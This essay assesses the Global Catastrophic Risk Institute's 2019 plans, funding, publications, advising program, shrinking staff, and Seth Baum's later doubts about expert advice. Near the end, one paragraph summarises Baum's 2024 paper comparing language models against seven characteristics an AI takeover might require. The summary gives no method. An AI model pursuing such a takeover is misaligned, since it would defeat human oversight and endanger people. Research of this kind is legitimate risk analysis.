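GCRI said its topic plans were more than it could probably do in 2019, so they are best read as a list of options for donors. That was honest, and reasonable for an institute that didn't know its income. It also meant that GCRI had promised very little, because it could leave out almost any item without breaking its word.

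### The $1.5 million request

GCRI asked for $1.5 million over three years. The annual figure, $500,000, was about three and a half times what it spent in 2018. The money would pay Baum, Barrett and de Neufville to work full-time, with a modest amount for new hires, contractors and other expenses. Once funding for these three leaders was secure, GCRI would look for more people through its networks. It expected to find opportunities that needed substantially more than $1.5 million.

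The number of full-time workers would only double, from about 1.5 to three. At the 2018 rate of roughly $93,000 per full-time worker, three would cost $280,000 a year. The remaining $220,000 would go to better pay, extra help and the reserve. Some of that increase was overdue, because the 2018 rate depended on Baum accepting too little pay. Still, a donor shouldn't have expected three and a half times as much work.

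Gordon Irlam's gift of $250,000 was a sixth of the $1.5 million GCRI requested. GCRI said the gift would mainly fund Baum and de Neufville during 2019, or at most $125,000 each. At that rate, all three leaders would cost $1.125 million over three years. That leaves $375,000 for the fiscal sponsor's fee and everything else, so the request looks reasonable.

Irlam wanted GCRI to expand its research and outreach so that society and companies would respond well to advanced AI. His gift covered six projects:

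- corporate governance of AI
- AI and national security
- whether AI ethics unduly favors humans
- cooperation between AI developers
- lessons from the governance of other risks
- finding and mentoring new people for the field

None of the six is the AI risk analysis that GCRI was struggling to finish, and the ethics project belonged to an area that GCRI had called tangential. The gift gave GCRI some stability for a year, but it was also an example of what Baum had complained about, donors paying for single risks. It did not directly support work on nuclear war, nanotechnology or the comparison of risks.

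GCRI's next priority was to bring Barrett on full-time. He had worked on both of the 2018 nuclear papers, so donors could look at his past work, which is the best part of the case for scaling up. The Forum reviewer thought that giving existing researchers more hours was a fairly low-risk way to grow, but warned that small organizations often become less productive as they expand. This warning is especially relevant to GCRI because Baum had done so much of its work in 2018. With more staff, he would probably have to spend more time managing people, though he might spend less time fundraising.

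GCRI argued that its growth would help other organizations too. While recruiting, it would meet and mentor promising people, and it could refer some of them to groups short of talent, especially senior talent. This is plausible, though GCRI would also compete with those groups for the same people.

Donors had to take much of the plan on trust. In the finance post, Baum gave no salaries, didn't give the size of the planned reserve, and set no targets for judging the work after a year. GCRI also said it might make another senior hire, someone Baum could "only discuss privately". He may have had a good reason, such as protecting a person who hadn't yet told their employer. A cautious donor could have followed Baum's advice about risk analysis and started small, by paying for Barrett's first year and waiting to see what he produced.

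## What became of the plans?

GCRI grew in 2019, though by much less than it had hoped. Its budget rose from around $140,000 to about $250,000, and de Neufville joined Baum in working full-time. GCRI didn't find the money to bring Barrett on full-time as well, so it ended the year with two of the three full-time leaders it wanted. It was still seeking up to $1.5 million, the same amount as a year earlier.

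| Plan for 2019 | What GCRI reported a year later |
|---|---|
| AI | The main focus, because most of the funding was for AI |
| Cross-risk evaluation and prioritization | Some work, including a paper on deflecting asteroids with nuclear explosives |
| Risk and decision analysis | Some work, including the same paper and a short article |
| Nuclear war | Some work, plus talks and policy discussions |
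| Solutions and strategy | Some work, without details |
| Aftermath of global catastrophe | None |
| Nanotechnology | None |
| Three full-time leaders | Two, Baum and de Neufville |
| $1.5 million over three years | A budget of about $250,000 a year, and reserves to early 2021 |

Funding shaped GCRI's choice of topics more than the plan did. Irlam had given his $250,000 for AI, and GCRI said it put AI first because of its funding. It still called nanotechnology and the aftermath of catastrophe important, but did no work on either.

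It's unclear whether GCRI followed through on its plan to use its contacts in Washington for its AI work. Irlam's gift covered AI and national security, but GCRI didn't mention Congress in its account of 2019. Most of the government work it described was international, such as discussions around a United Nations conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. GCRI also talked with people in the private sector about how to get companies to develop AI safely when doing so conflicts with their financial interests. It kept some conversations private, so its work with Congress may have continued unreported.

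### Fewer papers

GCRI counted five publications in 2019, and only one was a research paper in a journal. In that paper, published in *Risk Analysis*, Baum took up an example from the 2018 plans and asked whether a program to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives would reduce the risk from asteroids by more than it increased the risk of nuclear war. In its summary, GCRI said it might, even though asteroids may be by far the smaller risk. This could happen if the program removed most of the danger from asteroids and barely affected relations between nuclear powers.

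The second publication was a book chapter by Baum, de Neufville, Barrett and Ackerman, who drew lessons for AI from biotechnology, nuclear war, global warming and asteroids. The other three were shorter:

- a review in *Science* of Bryan Walsh's *End Times*, a journalist's introduction to catastrophic risk that also covers GCRI's own work
- an article for decision analysts on why these risks are hard to quantify, and why it is hard to get decision makers to use the results
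- an essay for the general public in *BBC Future*, based on the paper about civilization's long-term future

GCRI ended its account of the year by saying it had published in "top journals such as Science and Risk Analysis". This is accurate, but the *Science* piece was a one-page book review.

Even the count of five slightly overstates GCRI's output in 2019. GCRI had already worked on the asteroid paper in 2018, and the BBC essay retold a paper from that year. Baum's *Publications* now dates the book chapter to 2022. GCRI's budget per publication, a crude measure, rose from about $23,000 in 2018 to $50,000 in 2019.

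GCRI gave several reasons for the lower output. Many of its new papers were still in peer review, its writing had been slow and perhaps "too cautious", and de Neufville, in his first full-time year, had needed time to get up to speed.

The later record partly supports this. Baum lists eight research publications dated 2021, and three match projects Irlam had paid for in 2019. De Neufville and Baum reviewed research on collective action and applied it to AI, including races to build advanced systems. Another paper described how nine kinds of people and organizations, inside and outside a company, can push its AI work toward the public interest. In the third, Baum and his GCRI colleague Andrea Owe criticized the field of AI ethics for neglecting nonhumans. GCRI had expected de Neufville's papers within about a year, but the one on collective action took roughly a year and a half.

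Less came of the AI risk analysis that GCRI had hoped to finish. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a $60,000 grant from Irlam in 2018 for "AGI Project Interviews" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad humanlike abilities). These were probably the interviews that had proved so slow. Baum doesn't describe any of his later papers as based on them. In 2020 he argued in *Futures* that the best methods for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe are also the hardest to use, which is close to what GCRI had learned from the interviews.

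The Forum reviewer noticed the slowdown in 2019 and repeated GCRI's explanations without disputing them. The reviewer summarized three of the five publications without judging their quality, but called several papers from Oxford and Berkeley excellent. A year earlier, the same reviewer had warned that small organizations often become less productive as they expand. GCRI's slowdown fits that pattern, though a single year is weak evidence because papers take so long to appear.

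### The advising program

GCRI was happiest with a formal advising and collaboration program it began in mid-2019 for people who wanted to work on catastrophic risk. The program wasn't in the 2018 summary, but it had roots in the earlier plans, since Baum had always mentored younger researchers and Irlam's gift covered finding and mentoring new people.

Almost anyone could take part. In one of the open calls, de Neufville asked people to email him a short description of their background, their interests and what they hoped to get from the conversation. He also warned that GCRI couldn't pay collaborators.

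In its first year, GCRI dealt with more than 50 people, from undergraduates to senior professionals. It held 40 individual advising sessions, three group sessions, five themed group calls and one in-person meeting. It made 27 private introductions, some between participants and some to people in its wider networks. The main expense was $150 for a telephone service.

These numbers show that people wanted the advice and that GCRI could run a program across many countries without an office. GCRI thought demand was greatest in places where few other people worked on catastrophic risk, which is plausible, since a student at Oxford could find such advice nearby. The numbers don't show whether the advice was good, how many of the 27 introductions led to a job or a joint paper, or how many participants would have entered the field anyway.

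The $150 for telephone service also understates the program's cost because it leaves out staff time. Irlam's gift allowed at most about $10,000 a month for each of the two staff members, so if the program took one month of one person's work, that time could have cost nearly 70 times as much as the telephone service. That would still be cheap if even a few participants went on to do useful work, but GCRI published no follow-up that shows whether they did.

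GCRI did publish testimonials. One participant from 2021 called the experience "foundational" to developing a career, and another had come to GCRI set on doing research but without a topic. These comments describe help that a count of sessions can't capture. But people who got little out of a phone call rarely write testimonials, and GCRI chose which ones to publish.

GCRI kept the program going. In *Bio*, Baum puts the total at over 300 people in seven years, an average of more than 40 a year. By 2024 the program had shrunk to 23 people and 16 introductions, and GCRI itself had shrunk even more.

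### Money and staff after 2019

The $1.5 million request was for three years, so it's unfair to judge it on 2019 alone. Irlam gave another $250,000 for AI work in 2020. Baum also lists the following major grants, several of them from the investor Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund:

| Year of grant | From Irlam | Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (for 2019) | $250,000 | |
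| 2019 (for 2020) | $250,000 | |
| 2020 | | $140,000 |
| 2021 | $200,000 | $257,000 |
| 2022 | $200,000 | |
| 2023 | | |
| 2024 | | $53,000 |

The grants Baum lists up to the end of 2021 come to about $1.1 million, nearly three quarters of what GCRI had asked for. He lists only selected items, so the true total is somewhat higher. According to the EA Forum's page *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, the fund had given GCRI nearly $450,000 by June 2022, about $50,000 more than Baum lists from it up to then. The difference may be a 2019 grant, since GCRI thanked the fund that year and Baum lists no 2019 grant from it.

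So GCRI's fundraising went better than its 2019 report alone suggests, and its staff grew, peaking at five people in 2021-2022 according to GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). But at least $700,000 of the $1.1 million was for AI, and Irlam gave his money for one year's projects at a time, which is a poor basis for offering anyone a permanent job.

The large grants then stopped. Baum lists none for 2023 and only $53,000 for 2024. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had funded work on catastrophic risk, collapsed in late 2022, and GCRI issued a statement on the ethics of funding sources. It isn't clear whether the collapse cost GCRI anything.

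Barrett left his post as director of research in late 2024 to become a senior technical advisor at the Department of Homeland Security, working on risks to the country's infrastructure. Baum explained that the new job ruled out staying on as director. Barrett remained a senior advisor to GCRI, which in 2018 had wanted to hire him full-time more than anyone else. His move may not have been a bad result for the aim of getting officials to take risk analysis seriously, since the government now employed him as a risk expert.

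His departure left Baum as the only core team member. De Neufville and the others had already gone, and Baum didn't say why.

The research didn't shrink in proportion. GCRI reported five new publications in 2024, as many as in 2019. Four were journal papers, and the fifth was a survey of 168 scientists on the origin of COVID-19. Baum was an author of all five. GCRI had wanted more staff so that it could do more, but its published research depended mainly on him in both 2018 and 2024.

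### Baum's letter of 2024

Baum opened the 2024 report with a letter about how small GCRI had become. He wrote that even five people was "a rather small size" for an institute that had been active for a decade, and added, "I take full responsibility for this." GCRI had considered many possibilities, including disbanding. Baum decided to carry on because he still saw a need for an independent institute working across all the risks, and because work on one risk can make another worse.

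In 2018 he listed his own fundraising last among the reasons for GCRI's lack of money, but by 2024 he put his own responsibility first. He still cited one of the outside causes, an environment "more interested in targeted work on specific risks" than in GCRI's cross-risk agenda.

He no longer mentioned the chicken-and-egg problem of raising money for a small organization. The intervening years had partly tested that idea. GCRI more than doubled its staff, but this didn't bring in the larger sums it needed to keep growing. The idea could still be right, since five people may have been too few to attract big donors, but it explains less than it seemed to in 2018.

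The complaint about siloed funding has better support, because so much of GCRI's income was for AI. But siloing doesn't explain why even the AI funding stopped. Baum admitted that "there was still a lot that we could have done differently" and that he was now doing things he should have done long before. He didn't say what they were.

### GCRI in 2025 and 2026

The changes he had in mind probably included better communication with the public, since he promised they would become visible during 2025. GCRI launched a new website, gcri.org, in May 2025 and a YouTube channel that October (Baum 2026, *Updates*). It said it would phase out the old site, which holds the 2018 documents. GCRI had already announced in its 2022 report that it would try to contribute more to public debate.

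GCRI's output changed too, with five numbered commentaries in 2025 and sixteen in 2026 by July 1. Several were part of a symposium on world peace, which Baum values because better relations between rival countries would help with many risks at once. In August 2026 GCRI published a long report on how militaries affect catastrophic risk, through technology, environmental damage and disaster response as well as war. Baum wrote it with four colleagues who have backgrounds in military affairs and international security. The symposium and the report are both the kind of cross-risk work GCRI had struggled to fund in 2018.

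In 2024 Baum published a paper on whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could take over the world. He compared the models of the time with seven characteristics that a takeover might require, found that they fell short on all seven, and recommended checking new models against the same criteria. Models have become far more capable, so the result is out of date. In July 2026 Baum still considered a takeover in the near future unlikely, but saw "some worrying uncertainty".

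Baum was still executive director in 2026. The staff page on GCRI's old website lists no other staff, but GCRI hasn't kept the page current, since it omits Barrett from the senior advisors. GCRI may have hired someone since 2024, though Baum was probably still working largely alone.

### Baum's doubts about expert advice

Baum's thinking about how research reduces risk changed the most. In 2018 he had wanted GCRI to spend more time with decision makers. After the 2024 election he began to study American politics, because he believed the Trump administration had increased the risk of catastrophe and the threat to democracy. He concluded that many of the problems went back to the 1970s, when Americans began to take less part in civic life and to accept more inequality.

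In July 2026 Baum wrote that his own career had in some respects contributed to the decline. Experts like him usually give politically neutral advice directly to government officials. He argued that this "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process" and leaves no organized public ready to push back when officials later go wrong. He now wanted experts to help citizens organize, with technical knowledge guiding what they campaign for.

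His evidence was mostly historical. He believed that Americans who campaigned in the 1980s for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union had helped end the Cold War. In the 2010s, climate advocates fell short with an insider strategy, then succeeded after involving the grassroots. These are reasonable examples, but the effect of a mass movement is hard to isolate. The Soviet Union also had a reforming leader and a failing economy, and a claim that protesters helped end the Cold War needs at least as much support as a claim to have influenced congressional staff.

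GCRI's private talks with Washington insiders in 2018 seem to fit Baum's description closely, though he was writing about his career and profession in general and didn't mention them. If his later view is right, the talks had a weakness even if they went as well as he claimed, because they built no public support that could have protected any gains when the officials changed.

He still saw value in such work, writing that policy should be well informed and that he and his colleagues had "made many valuable contributions". "Cuts out" may also be too strong, since briefing a congressional aide doesn't obviously stop anyone else from organizing. In 2018 few members of the public were thinking about AI and national security, and experts who waited for a popular movement could have missed the chance to speak.

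Baum himself gave an example of how citizen campaigns can go wrong. He thinks public opposition to nuclear power is harmful because it rests on mistaken beliefs about the risks of different energy sources. GCRI had long used nuclear power to illustrate the need to weigh one risk against another, which mass campaigns are not well suited to do.

His new approach would also be difficult for GCRI to carry out. Organizing citizens takes many people, and so far Baum has mostly written about it. He thinks organizing helps elect better politicians, among other benefits, but American law bars tax-exempt charities from campaigning for candidates. If GCRI is still a project of a tax-exempt sponsor, as it was in 2018, other groups would have to do the campaigning.
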